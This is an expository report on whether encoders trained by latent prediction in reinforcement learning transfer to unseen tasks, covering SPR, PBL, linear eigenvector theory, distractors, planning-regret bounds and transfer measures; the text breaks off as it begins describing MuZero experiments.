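# Do representations learned by predicting future latents transfer to unseen reinforcement learning tasks, and how can this be tested?

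## Background: tasks, encoders, latent prediction and transfer

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Many agents receive large inputs, such as camera images. A neural network called the encoder turns each input into a shorter vector, the latent, which the agent uses instead of the raw input to choose its actions. Rewards can be too rare to train an encoder quickly, so researchers often add another training objective. One such objective is latent prediction, in which a small network is trained to predict, from the current latent and the agent's action, the latent that the same encoder will output a moment later. Papers also call this self-predictive learning or joint-embedding prediction (JEPA).

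Latent prediction often speeds up learning on the training task. It might also help on other tasks, because the encoder learns to predict the consequences of actions. These depend on the physics or rules of the environment, which many tasks share, whereas a reward is specific to one task. Testing for this transfer requires some care because "a new task" can mean very different changes, and the usual measures of success on new tasks can disagree.

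### A task and an agent

The standard mathematical model of a task is a Markov decision process. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each state, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

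One example is Walker, a simulated two-legged figure that moves in a vertical plane. It comes from *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018), a collection of control tasks built on a physics simulator. Walker's state consists of 18 numbers, and an action consists of six control signals, each between −1 and 1. The simulator is the transition function. At every step, the agent observes 24 numbers and receives a reward between 0 and 1. In the "stand" task, the reward depends on keeping the torso upright and above a minimum height; "walk" and "run" add a term for forward speed. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so total scores range from 0 to 1,000.

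The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and the policy should maximise the return, the discounted sum of rewards from the present moment on:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37, and a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 100. The value of a state is the expected return from that state when the agent follows its policy. The action value, Q, is the expected return if the agent takes a given action in that state and follows its policy afterwards.

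An actor-critic agent simultaneously trains an actor, which outputs actions, and a critic, which estimates Q. Suppose the critic's estimate for the walker's current posture and action is 60. The walker then receives a reward of 0.8, and the critic's estimate for the next step is 62. Including the reward gives a better estimate of the earlier value, 0.8 + 0.99 × 62 = 62.18, so training moves the critic's estimate from 60 towards 62.18. Training also shifts the actor towards actions with high Q estimates. Both the actor and the critic take the latent as input, and the critic's error is also used to update the encoder, which is how reward shapes the encoder.

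Walker's 24 observed numbers give its full state, but a single camera frame would not, because it shows no velocities. Agents that work from images therefore encode a stack of recent frames or use a recurrent network, which carries a summary of past observations forward.

### The latent-prediction loss

Latent prediction normally enters as an auxiliary loss, an objective that joins the reward-based one in order to shape the encoder. The agent minimises the sum of its usual loss and λ times the auxiliary loss, where λ sets the weight. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, compared many such agents and reduced the idea to a single squared distance:

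$$L = \left\| g(z_t, a_t) - \mathrm{sg}\big(\bar f(o_{t+1})\big) \right\|^2, \qquad z_t = f(o_t)$$

The encoder f turns the current observation $o_t$ into the latent $z_t$. The predictor g takes that latent and the action $a_t$. Walker's actions have 6 numbers, so if its latent had 50, g would take 56 numbers and return 50. The prediction target comes from applying $\bar f$, a copy of the encoder, to the next observation. Many agents update the copy's weights by the rule $\bar f \leftarrow \tau \bar f + (1-\tau) f$. With τ = 0.99 the copy moves one hundredth of the way towards the current encoder at each update, and with τ = 0 it equals the current encoder. The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient, which means treating the target as a constant when computing weight updates.

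The loss also applies outside reinforcement learning. *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) states it without actions, for any input that can be split into a visible part and a hidden part.

The latent-prediction loss is zero if the encoder outputs the same vector for every observation and the predictor always returns that vector. This failure, called collapse, discards everything the agent might need. The critic's loss also compares one network output with a later one, but its target includes reward, which rules out a constant output wherever rewards vary. Ni and colleagues point out that latent prediction has no such constraint. Collapse can also be partial, with latents that still differ from one another but only along a few directions.

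Without the stop-gradient, training can reduce the error by making the current latent more informative or by moving the target towards the prediction. Moving the target can lead to collapse. The stop-gradient prevents this within each update by treating the target as fixed, so only the prediction can move. A constant encoder still has zero loss, so the stop-gradient works by changing the path of training rather than by removing the collapsed solution. *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020), which popularised the recipe for images, hypothesised that a predictor and a slow-moving target together steer training away from collapse. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) derives non-collapsed solutions under stop-gradient in closed form for a deliberately simple model. The formal results for reinforcement learning come later in this report.

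Experimental results mostly agree with this. On simulated bodies, Ni and colleagues started encoders with 50 independent latent directions and counted how many remained. When gradients flowed into the target, both the count and the agents' returns fell sharply. With either form of stop-gradient, fewer directions were lost. On 20 grid-world puzzles with rare rewards, however, only the slowly updated copy preserved the latents' variety. The τ = 0 version lost some of it, even though its gradient was also blocked. Researchers therefore often add other safeguards. *Latent-Foresight* (2026), a method for forecasting in latents, combines stop-gradients with a loss for reconstructing the input. *VPFlow* (2026) trains its predicted latents to yield correct values for reaching a goal, which a constant latent could not do.

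Predicting pixels avoids collapse because the target is the real image, but it makes the encoder account for visual detail that may be irrelevant to the task. A contrastive loss operates in latent space and avoids collapse by training the encoder to distinguish the true future from unrelated moments, but it needs those moments as negative examples.

### From PBL to world models

Guo, Avila Pires and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Latent-Predictive Representations for Multitask Reinforcement Learning*, applied latent prediction to a large set of tasks. Their method, Predictions of Bootstrapped Latents (PBL), uses a slightly different loss from the generic one. A recurrent network summarises everything the agent has seen, and PBL predicts latents up to 20 steps ahead from that summary and the upcoming actions. A separate network produces those latents and learns by predicting the summary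 from the current observation. Neither prediction passes gradients into its target.

The researchers tested PBL on DMLab-30, a suite of 30 navigation and puzzle tasks in first-person 3D scenes. One agent learned all 30 without being told which task it was in. They reported human-normalised scores, on which 0 is random play and 100 is a human's score, and capped each task at 100 before averaging. Over 16 runs, PBL scored higher than three other auxiliary losses throughout training. Each longer prediction horizon they tried helped with learned latents, but predicting further ahead did not help when they replaced those latents with random projections of the observations. On 57 Atari games, again with one agent for all, the advantage was smaller, and PBL was significantly better on seven.

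These scores come from the tasks the agent trained on, and the final figures average the last 500 million of 10 billion training frames. Episodes varied in their details, but no task was held out. The results therefore show that latent prediction can improve multitask learning, but they do not test transfer. Guo and colleagues suggested that PBL "may have learned a representation that better captures the shared, latent structure" across tasks, and proposed transfer experiments as future work.

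Self-Predictive Representations (SPR) is closer to the generic loss and became the usual reference point. Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations*, added it to Rainbow, which has no separate actor and takes the action with the highest estimated value. SPR predicts up to five steps ahead by applying the predictor repeatedly, and compares the directions of the predicted and actual vectors, ignoring their lengths. Each of 26 Atari games had its own agent, trained on only 100,000 steps of experience, about two hours of play.

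SPR reached a median score of 0.415 across games, on a scale where a human scores 1. Part of this came from randomly shifting and recolouring the images during training, so the fair comparison is Rainbow with the same image changes. That control had a median of 0.346, and the gap was wider on the mean (0.704 for SPR against 0.480). Predicting only one step ahead beat the control on the mean (0.570) but not on the median (0.301). Removing the stop-gradient cut SPR's median to 0.278. Using a plain squared distance, which depends on the lengths of the vectors, cut it to 0.040, barely above random play. Ni and colleagues used the plain squared loss successfully on simulated bodies, so this result suggests that safeguards against collapse do not automatically carry over from one domain to another. Schwarzer and colleagues listed new tasks as future work.

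The loss was later used in agents with a world model, a learned model that predicts what follows an action. The predictor g is already a world model that operates on latents, and an agent can use it for planning, which means choosing actions by simulating their outcomes. EfficientZero and TD-MPC, two planning agents in the comparison by Ni and colleagues, train on latent prediction together with reward prediction. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) added SPR's loss to MuZero, a planning agent whose model otherwise learns only to predict rewards, values and actions. The loss is also still used in its original role. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) applies SPR, still with five-step prediction, to agents that learn from a continuous stream of experience. Planning complicates the question of transfer, because the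 same loss trains both the encoder and the world model, and a better score could come from either.

### What can be new at test time

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of related tasks as one decision process with an extra variable, the context, which stays constant during an episode. The context can alter the starting state, the appearance of observations, the dynamics or the reward. Agents are trained on some contexts and tested on others. The older benchmarks catalogued in the survey test agents on new levels far more than on new rewards. Of the 55 environments, 42 varied the starting state, which includes the layout of a level, while only 20 varied the reward, 19 varied the dynamics, and none varied the reward alone.

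A new level of a game keeps the same rules and goal, but the encoder has to recognise familiar things in new arrangements. Procgen is a suite of 16 video games that generate their own levels. Its standard protocol is to train an agent on 200 levels of a game and test it on the full range of that game's levels.

A new reward changes what counts as success but leaves the environment unchanged. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) tests agents on standing, walking, running and flipping with the same Walker body. Everything an encoder has learned about how that body moves remains true across these tasks, so the case for latent prediction is most plausible here. A new goal is a narrower change, usually a different target within one family of rewards. The same study uses 20 target positions in a four-room maze. Levels, goals and rewards are not sharply distinct categories. Anand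 and colleagues distinguish procedural generalisation, to new configurations of an environment, from task generalisation, to new reward functions, but they include a new goal location among their examples of both.

With a new game, pictures, rules and reward all change together. Two Atari games may share little beyond the screen format and the joystick.

A new body changes what the observations and actions mean. *TwinJEPA* (2026) includes both Walker and Cheetah, a planar running figure, because they differ in build and control dynamics. Each has six control signals, but Cheetah supplies 17 observed numbers and Walker 24, so an encoder built for one cannot accept the other's input without padding or a switch to images. A change in dynamics can be subtler. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), properties such as gravity or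 friction vary while the reward stays fixed. The encoder may still extract the right quantities even though the predictor gets their next values wrong.

### Ways of measuring transfer

The strictest measure is the zero-shot score, an agent's performance on a held-out task before any gradient update on it. Kirk and colleagues exclude all training on the test tasks and all data from them, although an agent with memory may adapt within an episode. When the reward is new, the agent usually needs some description of it. Even a good encoder can't supply the information that Walker is now rewarded for flipping, so a low zero-shot score can result from missing information rather than a poor latent.

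In fine-tuning, the pretrained agent keeps learning on the held-out task. Researchers plot its score against the amount of new experience and compare the curve with that of a from-scratch control, which uses the same algorithm without pretraining. If the pretrained agent ends up worse than the control, this is negative transfer. Fine-tuning is close to how people would use such an agent, but the actor, the critic and any world model usually start pretrained along with the encoder, so researchers cannot tell from the curve which of them helped.

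Freezing the encoder and training a new head (an actor and critic) on top of it tests whether the latents are already good enough to learn the new task from. This test can underrate an encoder that needs only a small correction.

A probe is a small model trained to predict a known quantity from an encoder's latents. The encoder is frozen, or at least receives no gradients from the probe. Guo and colleagues placed a randomly moving agent in a room with a red cube and trained a probe to locate the cube. PBL's latents still encoded the cube's position long after the agent had looked away, and did so much better than those of the random-projection variant. Such a result shows that the latents contain the information, but not whether an actor could learn to use it.

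The measures can differ widely for a single agent. On a robot-arm benchmark with ten training tasks, Anand and colleagues' MuZero agent succeeded in 97.6% of episodes on the training tasks, 26.5% on held-out tasks zero-shot, and 94.1% on held-out tasks after fine-tuning. Even the 94.1% means little without a comparison to a control agent trained from scratch with the same experience.

A high score on the training tasks does not show that an agent's representations transfer to new ones. Kirk and colleagues define the generalisation gap as the average return on training tasks minus the average return on test tasks, and they note that it is always zero when the two sets are the same. A large network could do well on 30 tasks by learning 30 separate solutions, and its average score would not distinguish it from an agent with one shared understanding of the tasks.

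PBL's scores on individual tasks illustrate this worry. Its largest gain over pixel control, the strongest established auxiliary loss at the time, was on "natlab fixed large map", where it scored 93.3 against 39.4. On the companion task with randomised maps, the two were level within the margin of error, at 86.0 and 85.2. PBL gained about 13 points on a third task, also with varying maps, so memorising one map cannot explain all of its gains. But if the 54-point gain does come from memorising the fixed map, it would disappear on a different map, and the training score would be the same whether or not the agent had memorised the map.

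## What latent prediction makes an encoder keep, in theory

Researchers cannot tell from training scores whether an encoder will help on a new task, but they can work it out mathematically in small enough problems. An encoder with fewer dimensions than the environment has states must discard some information. If a new reward depends on that information, no critic trained on the encoder's frozen latents can recover it. Several groups have worked out what latent prediction keeps, mostly by replacing the neural networks with matrices.

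### The linear model

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that follows one fixed policy in an environment with n states. Together, the policy and environment give a transition matrix P, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j. The encoder is a table Φ with one row per state and k columns, where k is smaller than n. Each state's row is its latent. The predictor is a k-by-k matrix G that maps the current latent to a prediction of the next one. It does not take the action as input, and the setup includes no reward.

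In this model the predictor is always the best possible one for the current encoder, as if it learned much faster, and a stop-gradient holds the target fixed. Suppose also that the training data contain all states equally often and that the columns of Φ start orthonormal, meaning that they have length 1 and stand at right angles. Training in very small steps then follows

$$G = \Phi^{\top} P\, \Phi, \qquad \frac{d\Phi}{dt} = (I - \Phi\Phi^{\top})\, P\, \Phi\, G^{\top}$$

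The factor $(I - \Phi\Phi^{\top})$ removes from each update anything the current columns can already express. The columns can therefore rotate together but cannot shrink or turn towards one another, so the encoder cannot collapse. Both the fast predictor and the stop-gradient help prevent collapse. In 100 randomly generated problems with two columns, the columns became more alike when gradients flowed into the target or when the predictor was noisy. Training in finite steps, as every real agent does, also caused partial collapse.

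The columns rotate towards eigenvectors of P. An eigenvector assigns a number to every state so that the expected number one step later is the current number times a constant λ, the eigenvalue. With λ = 1, the expected number stays the same. With λ = −1, it flips sign at every step, which is just as predictable. With λ = 0, the expected next number is zero from every state, so the current number doesn't help predict the next one.

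Tang and colleagues proved that if P is symmetric, training never lowers the sum of the squared entries of G. When the columns of Φ are eigenvectors of P, this sum equals the sum of their squared eigenvalues. It is largest when Φ spans the k eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues. Latent prediction therefore moves the encoder towards whatever is most predictable about the next step.

Training may not reach the leading eigenvectors, because it stops at any set of k eigenvectors. In a two-state environment where the agent switches state with probability 0.9, the eigenvalues are 1 and −0.8, and a one-dimensional encoder that starts near the second eigenvector never reaches the first. Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues (2024) later proved in *When does Self-Prediction help?* that if all eigenvalues are positive, stopping points made of lesser eigenvectors are unstable, so a slight disturbance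 lets training leave them. Their proof does not need P to be symmetric.

Symmetry is the least realistic of the assumptions. It requires a move from state A to state B to be as likely as the reverse. Falls, one-way doors and most purposeful behaviour violate this. In 100 random problems without symmetry, Tang and colleagues saw the sum dip in some runs, although it generally ended far above its starting value. They also built a three-state problem in which it barely moved. They addressed this by training two encoders, one predicting forwards in time and one backwards, which learn singular vectors (a counterpart of eigenvectors that suits non-symmetric matrices).

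### A ring of four states

For example, in a ring of four states, an agent moves at each step to one of its two neighbours with equal probability. The transition matrix P is symmetric, with eigenvalues 1, 0, 0 and −1. The eigenvector for 1 is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the eigenvector for −1 is (1, −1, 1, −1). A two-dimensional encoder that reaches the maximum keeps exactly these two eigenvectors.

Suppose a new task now assigns a reward to each state, while the agent goes on walking at random. The value of each state solves

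$$V = r + \gamma P V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} r$$

If the reward is an eigenvector of P with eigenvalue λ, then PV = λV, and the value V is the reward divided by 1 − γλ. With γ = 0.9, this gives the following.

| Reward in the four states | Eigenvalue | Value | Two-dimensional encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 10 × reward | represents it exactly |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | −1 | 0.526 × reward | represents it exactly |
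| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0 | 1 × reward | represents none of it |
| (1, −1, −1, 1) | 0 | 1 × reward | represents none of it |

The same encoder transfers perfectly to the alternating reward and not at all to (1, 1, −1, −1). A more powerful critic would not help. The first and third states have the same latent, because the constant and alternating vectors each have equal first and third entries, but under (1, 1, −1, −1) the two states have values 1 and −1. Any critic that takes only the latent must return the same number for both, and the best such number is 0. Separating the two states requires further training of the encoder.

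An average over many rewards can hide this. If the reward in each state is an independent random number with mean zero, the two directions the encoder keeps account for 98% of the expected squared value. Almost all of that comes from the constant direction, which adds the same amount to every state's value and so doesn't help rank the states. Without the constant direction, the encoder accounts for only 12% of the remaining expected squared value.

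The table also shows that a predictable direction can matter little for long-run value. The alternating direction is perfectly predictable but has the smallest multiplier of the four, because rewards that switch sign at every step largely cancel out. When all eigenvalues are positive, a direction with a larger eigenvalue is both easier to predict and more important to long-run value.

### When the predictor sees actions

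Most agents give the predictor the action. Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning*, extended the linear analysis to this case with a separate predictor matrix for each action. They added the assumptions that the agent chooses actions uniformly at random, that every action has a symmetric transition matrix, and that these matrices share their eigenvectors. An eigenvector then has one eigenvalue $\lambda_a$ per action a. Without actions, the encoder ranks eigenvectors by the square of the mean eigenvalue. With actions, it ranks them by the mean of the squares, and the two differ by a variance:

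$$\operatorname{mean}(\lambda_a^2) = \big(\operatorname{mean}(\lambda_a)\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\lambda_a)$$

So a predictor that sees actions also favours features on which the actions have different effects.

The result for the ring changes under this rule. Suppose the four states are the corners of a square and the agent has two actions, one that moves it along a horizontal edge and one that moves it along a vertical edge. An agent that picks between them at random performs the same random walk as before. The vector (1, 1, −1, −1) has eigenvalue 1 under one action and −1 under the other. The mean of these eigenvalues is 0, which is why the encoder without actions drops the vector, but the mean of their squares is 1. All four eigenvectors now score 1. A two-dimensional encoder must still lose two of them, but which two depends on where training starts, so the reward that was always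 lost before is now as likely to be kept as any other.

Khetarpal and colleagues also connected latent prediction to unseen rewards. If the reward in each state is random and no direction is favoured, then under their assumptions, minimising the latent-prediction loss is equivalent to minimising an average error over all such rewards. Part of that error measures how well the latents fit the expected reward one step ahead, and the rest measures how well they fit the expected projection of the reward onto the encoder, also one step ahead. With actions, each action has its own fit. The result concerns average transfer, but only for one-step quantities. For example, with the reward (1, 1, −1, −1), the expected next reward under the random walk is zero from every state, so the encoder without actions fits it perfectly. But the value also includes the current reward, which this encoder cannot represent.

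The researchers therefore tested full values on random problems with 10 states and 4 actions. They trained four-dimensional encoders and measured how well a linear readout fitted the true values of random rewards. Over 100 runs, the error on state values was 6.32 without actions and 6.48 with them. The errors on action values were also close, at 8.31 and 8.01. The clear difference was in the advantage (how much better an action is than the policy's average), where the error fell from 0.76 without actions to 0.61 with them. An encoder trained only on the variance term did better still on advantages (0.43), but its error on state values was about 10,000. This is probably because it drops the constant direction, which has the same eigenvalue under every action and therefore zero variance.

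Access to actions improved neural-network agents' performance on three of four Minigrid puzzles and two of three classic control tasks, and made no difference on the other two. Each agent was tested on the task it was trained on.

### Enough for the training reward

The linear results describe latent prediction alone. Real agents combine it with a reward-based loss, and Ni and colleagues asked what an encoder keeps if it satisfies both objectives exactly. Their two conditions are that the latent and the action determine both the expected reward and the probabilities of the next latent.

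If two observations have the same latent, the first condition means that each action gives the same expected reward from both. The second means that each action also leads to the same distribution over next latents, so the same reasoning applies at every later step until the episode ends. The best achievable return is therefore the same from both observations, and merging them doesn't lower the return the agent can achieve. An encoder that satisfies both conditions is sufficient for optimal values on the training task, no matter what else it discards.

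A separate reward predictor turns out to be unnecessary. If the critic has learned the optimal action values Q exactly and the second condition holds, the expected reward follows by subtraction:

$$R(z, a) = Q(z, a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(z', a')\big]$$

where z is the current latent and z′ the next one. This covers agents such as SPR, which train a value function and a latent predictor but no reward predictor. There is a gap between the condition and the practical loss, though. Where outcomes are random, a squared distance pins down only the average next latent, and the argument above needs its whole distribution.

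None of this carries over to a new reward, because the argument depends on the training reward. In the ring, suppose an encoder trained on the alternating reward merges the first state with the third and the second with the fourth. The latent determines the reward, and every action leads from one merged state to the other, so both conditions hold exactly and the encoder is perfect for its training task. Under the reward (1, 1, −1, −1), however, each merged state combines a state with reward 1 and a state with reward −1.

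Training on several rewards in the same environment narrows the gap. If the latent and action determine each of ten expected rewards, they also determine any weighted sum of the ten, so the argument for optimal values also applies to that sum. (Successor features use the same linearity to compute values for new rewards directly.) The training rewards determine which distinctions the encoder has to make, and latent prediction adds the distinctions needed to predict those, such as whether the agent is carrying a key that will later open a door to a reward. The argument gives no guarantee for a held-out reward that is not a weighted sum of the training rewards, so a broad set of training rewards could account for good transfer even where latent prediction contributes little.

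### Distractors, and help from the reward

Observations often contain things that move predictably but are unrelated to reward. Voelcker and colleagues modelled this as two independent processes running in parallel, only one of which determines the reward. The eigenvalues of the combined process are the products of the eigenvalues of the two processes. Suppose the rewarded process has eigenvalues 1 and 0.6, and the distractor, such as a slowly drifting background, has eigenvalues 1 and 0.9. The combined eigenvalues are then 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.54. A two-dimensional encoder trained only by latent prediction keeps the constant feature and the background, and loses the only feature that affects reward. If the distractor is pure noise, its second eigenvalue is 0, so the encoder drops it.

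Adding the critic's loss can correct this. Voelcker and colleagues assumed that the reward is a combination of at most k eigenvectors, not necessarily the most predictable ones. They proved that some encoder then has zero value error and is a stationary point of both losses, so latent prediction does not push the encoder away from this solution. A loss for reconstructing the next observation can push it away when the reward lies outside the directions that loss tends to preserve. Whether training converges to the zero-error encoder remains open.

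Reconstruction should do better by itself, since in this model it learns the top singular vectors, which an earlier proof shows are the best choice when nothing is known about the reward. Experiments with a standard value-learning agent on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, partly supported both predictions. With 30 runs per setting, latent prediction was the better addition to the critic's loss in three of the five games. When only the auxiliary loss trained the encoder, reconstruction was significantly better, and latent prediction learned nothing useful in several games. The exception was Seaquest, the game with the rarest rewards, where reconstruction worked much better alone than alongside the critic's loss.

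The distractor tests gave the theory less support. The researchers appended either random noise or two independent copies of the game Freeway to the observations. Latent prediction had a small advantage in some games with noise, but no method had a clear advantage with the copies of Freeway, and in several of those cases no agent learned at all. The theory also predicted that latent prediction would withstand a random scrambling of the observations. It mostly did not, although in two games it recovered more of the lost performance than the alternatives did.

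The effect of latent prediction often depends on the environment. In *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025), an actor-critic agent's latent-prediction loss was crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others. The paper suggests that the loss helps retain information when the reward signal is uninformative. If so, the loss could help on a training task because rewards there are sparse, and this benefit would not indicate how well the encoder suits other rewards.

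### What reward learning captures unaided

Ordinary value learning, like latent prediction, can make an encoder absorb some of the structure of an environment. *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (Lyle and Rowland, 2021) showed this. Each update to a critic uses its estimate for the next state, so the update depends on the transition matrix P. As the estimates approach the true values, the remaining error aligns with the leading eigenvector of P. This happens even in an environment with no reward.

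The effect on encoders is easiest to analyse when very many critics share one encoder and their own weights stay fixed. If all the critics predict the same return and rewards are zero, the encoder's columns approach the span of the top eigenvectors of the transition matrix $P$, but also shrink towards zero. If each critic instead predicts the return for its own random reward, the encoder does not collapse, and is eventually characterised by the singular vectors of $(I - \gamma P)^{-1}$, the matrix that turns rewards into values. These are the best features on average when nothing is known about the reward.

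On the ring, this rule and latent prediction without actions keep different directions. The singular values are the multipliers in the table (10, 1, 1 and 0.526), so the best two-dimensional encoder for an unknown reward keeps the constant direction and one of the two that latent prediction drops, and discards the alternating one. Predicting the values of random rewards is therefore a serious alternative to latent prediction for preparing an encoder for unseen rewards. Lyle and Rowland tested it as an auxiliary loss on Atari games. It did well when rewards were sparse, notably on Montezuma's Revenge, but was unstable on Seaquest. They did not test it on held-out games.

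A multitask agent's encoder, trained on many rewards without latent prediction, will still have learned much of the environment's dynamics, so its transfer is the baseline for measuring what latent prediction adds.

### Longer prediction horizons

In the analysis by Tang and colleagues, predicting n steps ahead replaces P with its n-th power, which keeps the same eigenvectors and raises each eigenvalue to the n-th power. After five steps, an eigenvalue of 0.9 becomes 0.59 and an eigenvalue of 0.5 becomes 0.03. The eigenvectors differ more in predictability, but their order by absolute eigenvalue does not change. The ideal encoder in the symmetric linear model is therefore the same for every horizon, so any benefit of predicting further ahead has to come from how training proceeds or from something the model leaves out.

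If the encoder instead predicts a discounted sum of future latents, the same algebra gives each eigenvector a weight of λ/(1 − γλ), where γ now sets how far ahead the prediction reaches. One-step prediction ranks an eigenvector with eigenvalue −0.6 above one with eigenvalue 0.5. With γ = 0.8, their weights are −0.41 and 0.83, so the order reverses in favour of the direction that changes slowly and matters more for value.

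Fang and Stachenfeld (2023), in *Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain*, used a loss of this second kind in a small transfer experiment. Their agent learned to reach a hidden goal in an 8-by-8 grid. They then froze the encoder, moved the goal and retrained only the value network. All agents learned the first goal quickly, but those with longer prediction horizons learned the second goal faster. Predicting more than one step ahead was enough to help, and the effect was stronger with larger latents. With longer horizons, the latents for the grid's corners were also more distinct, which suggests that the encoder captured the overall layout better.

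Every agent in that comparison used latent prediction, so the comparison shows the effect of the horizon rather than of the loss. The loss also pushed apart the latents of randomly chosen observations, so it was partly contrastive. Only the goal's location changed, while the grid, its appearance and its rules stayed the same.

### A bound on planning regret

The results so far concern how well latents support values. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, instead bounded how well an agent can plan with them. Their planner receives an observation of the goal, encodes it, and searches for the actions whose predicted final latent lies closest to the goal's. Its regret is the probability that the best possible actions would reach the goal minus the probability that the chosen ones do. For plans of a single step they proved that

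$$\text{average regret} \le 2c\,\sqrt{\max_a R(a)}$$

where R(a) is the pretraining error for action a and c depends on how often the different start and goal states occur. For plans of T steps, the bound is multiplied by T, and c becomes a worst case over start and goal states instead of an average, so rare start states can make it far larger. Better latent prediction therefore guarantees better planning, at least once the error is small enough for the bound to bite.

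The pretraining error has two sources: too few latent dimensions and too little data. If the number of latent dimensions, k, is too small, the encoder leaves out part of the dynamics. The size of this part is the sum of the squared singular values beyond the k-th of a matrix that records which observations follow which under action a. The error from too little data typically grows with k. Predicting raw observations is the extreme case, in which nothing is left out but the error from limited data is greatest. In a simulated point-mass task with noisy observations, latent and observation prediction did equally well on short plans, and latent prediction did better as the noise and plan length increased.

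The proof assumes a loss with unit-length latents and a penalty on overlap with unrelated observations instead of a stop-gradient. It also assumes that the average probability of goal states is the same after every action, and the multi-step version requires deterministic dynamics. More important for transfer, it assumes that transition probabilities are the same in pretraining and evaluation. The theorem covers new goals, since the planner receives the goal only at test time. Its guarantee is weaker for start states that were rare in pretraining, because c grows as start states become rarer. It does not cover changed dynamics or rewards other than reaching a goal, so it does not extend to general changes in the task distribution.

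Even where the guarantee applies, it can be uninformative. Under deterministic dynamics, the matrix has one singular value of exactly 1 for each distinct state the action can lead to. On the ring, the matrix for an action that always moves clockwise has four such values. A two-dimensional encoder therefore leaves an error of at least 2. If all states are equally common, the one-step bound on regret is 2√2, about 2.8, even though regret can never exceed 1. The multi-step theorem assumes determinism throughout, so it is informative only if the latent has at least as many dimensions as there are states the action can lead to. The finite-data version adds a constant that is at least 1 for discrete states. The bound explains why prediction error and planning should be related, but it is too loose to be useful for an encoder that compresses heavily.

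### When the theory predicts transfer

In the symmetric linear model, the condition on the reward can be written down exactly. Split the new reward into eigenvectors, with $c_i$ the amount of the i-th one. The squared error in the values, for an agent that keeps the same policy, is

$$\text{error} = \sum_{i\ \text{not kept}} \left(\frac{c_i}{1 - \gamma\lambda_i}\right)^2$$

Transfer is good when the new reward varies mainly along directions that the encoder has kept. Losing a slowly changing direction causes the largest error. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, the formula multiplies the missing part of the reward by about 9 before squaring it. In a body such as Walker's, height, posture and speed probably change slowly and predictably. Rewards for standing, walking and running depend on these, so the theory gives some reason to expect good transfer to them. Transfer would be much harder for a reward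 tied to a brief event that nothing earlier in the data helps predict.

The tasks must also share dynamics, though not in every detail. If a change to the environment alters the eigenvalues but not the eigenvectors the encoder kept, the encoder can still represent the same rewards and their new values. If the change alters those eigenvectors, latent prediction can do harm. Fang and Stachenfeld tested this by keeping the goal in place and shuffling the connections between all the states of their grid. Agents with the predictive loss, whose latents were organised around the old connections, then learned more slowly than agents trained only to push random latents apart.

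The least obvious condition is the agent's behaviour, which matters because P depends on the policy as well as the environment. If the agent on the ring stands still half of the time, the eigenvalue of the alternating vector rises from −1 to 0, and the two eigenvalues of 0 rise to 0.5. When the predictor doesn't receive actions, a three-dimensional encoder now represents (1, 1, −1, −1) exactly and the alternating reward not at all, the reverse of the original result, even though the environment is the same. Giving the predictor the action should make the encoder less sensitive to the policy, and Khetarpal and colleagues found it much more robust to changes in the policy that collected the data. In the experiment with shuffled connections, transfer was worse when the agent had behaved less randomly during training.

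A new reward usually calls for new behaviour, so transfer tests rarely meet this condition fully. Lyle and Rowland measured the effect in a small chain of states. They improved a policy step by step and checked how well features computed for one policy fitted the value functions of later ones. The singular vectors of $(I - \gamma P)^{-1}$ generally transferred better than eigenvectors or random features, but the fit worsened as the policies grew further apart. When they added the current value function to each set of features, the eigenvectors best fitted the value function of the next policy.

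*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022) describes capacity loss, in which a neural network gradually becomes less able to fit new targets as reinforcement learning proceeds. Because of capacity loss, which the matrix analysis leaves out, a pretrained encoder could hold the right information and still fine-tune badly.

The linear models also give every state its own row in the encoder's table, so they can't predict how an encoder will represent a state that was absent from training. This simplification is reasonable for new rewards and goals in a familiar environment. But in a new level of a game, nearly every image is new. Whether the encoder maps these images to useful latents depends on the network and the variety of its training data, and only experiments can determine whether it does.

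## New levels and new tasks: MuZero on Procgen and Meta-World

In an early experiment on this question, Anand and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero, a planning agent, with and without latent prediction, and tested it on new levels of video games and on new robot-arm tasks. Latent prediction helped on the new levels but not on the new tasks. The gain on new levels was notable because, earlier that year, Mazoure, MacAlpine and colleagues had written in *Cross-Trajectory Representation Learning for Zero-Shot Generalization in RL* that they knew of no reward-free auxiliary loss that substantially improved zero-shot performance over learning from reward alone.

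### MuZero and the three auxiliary losses

MuZero's encoder turns the last 15 observations into a latent. A dynamics network takes a latent and an action and outputs the next latent. MuZero applies this network several times in a row, and from each latent along the way it predicts the reward, the value and its own choice of action (the policy). The standard agent learns only from the errors in these predictions, here up to five steps ahead:

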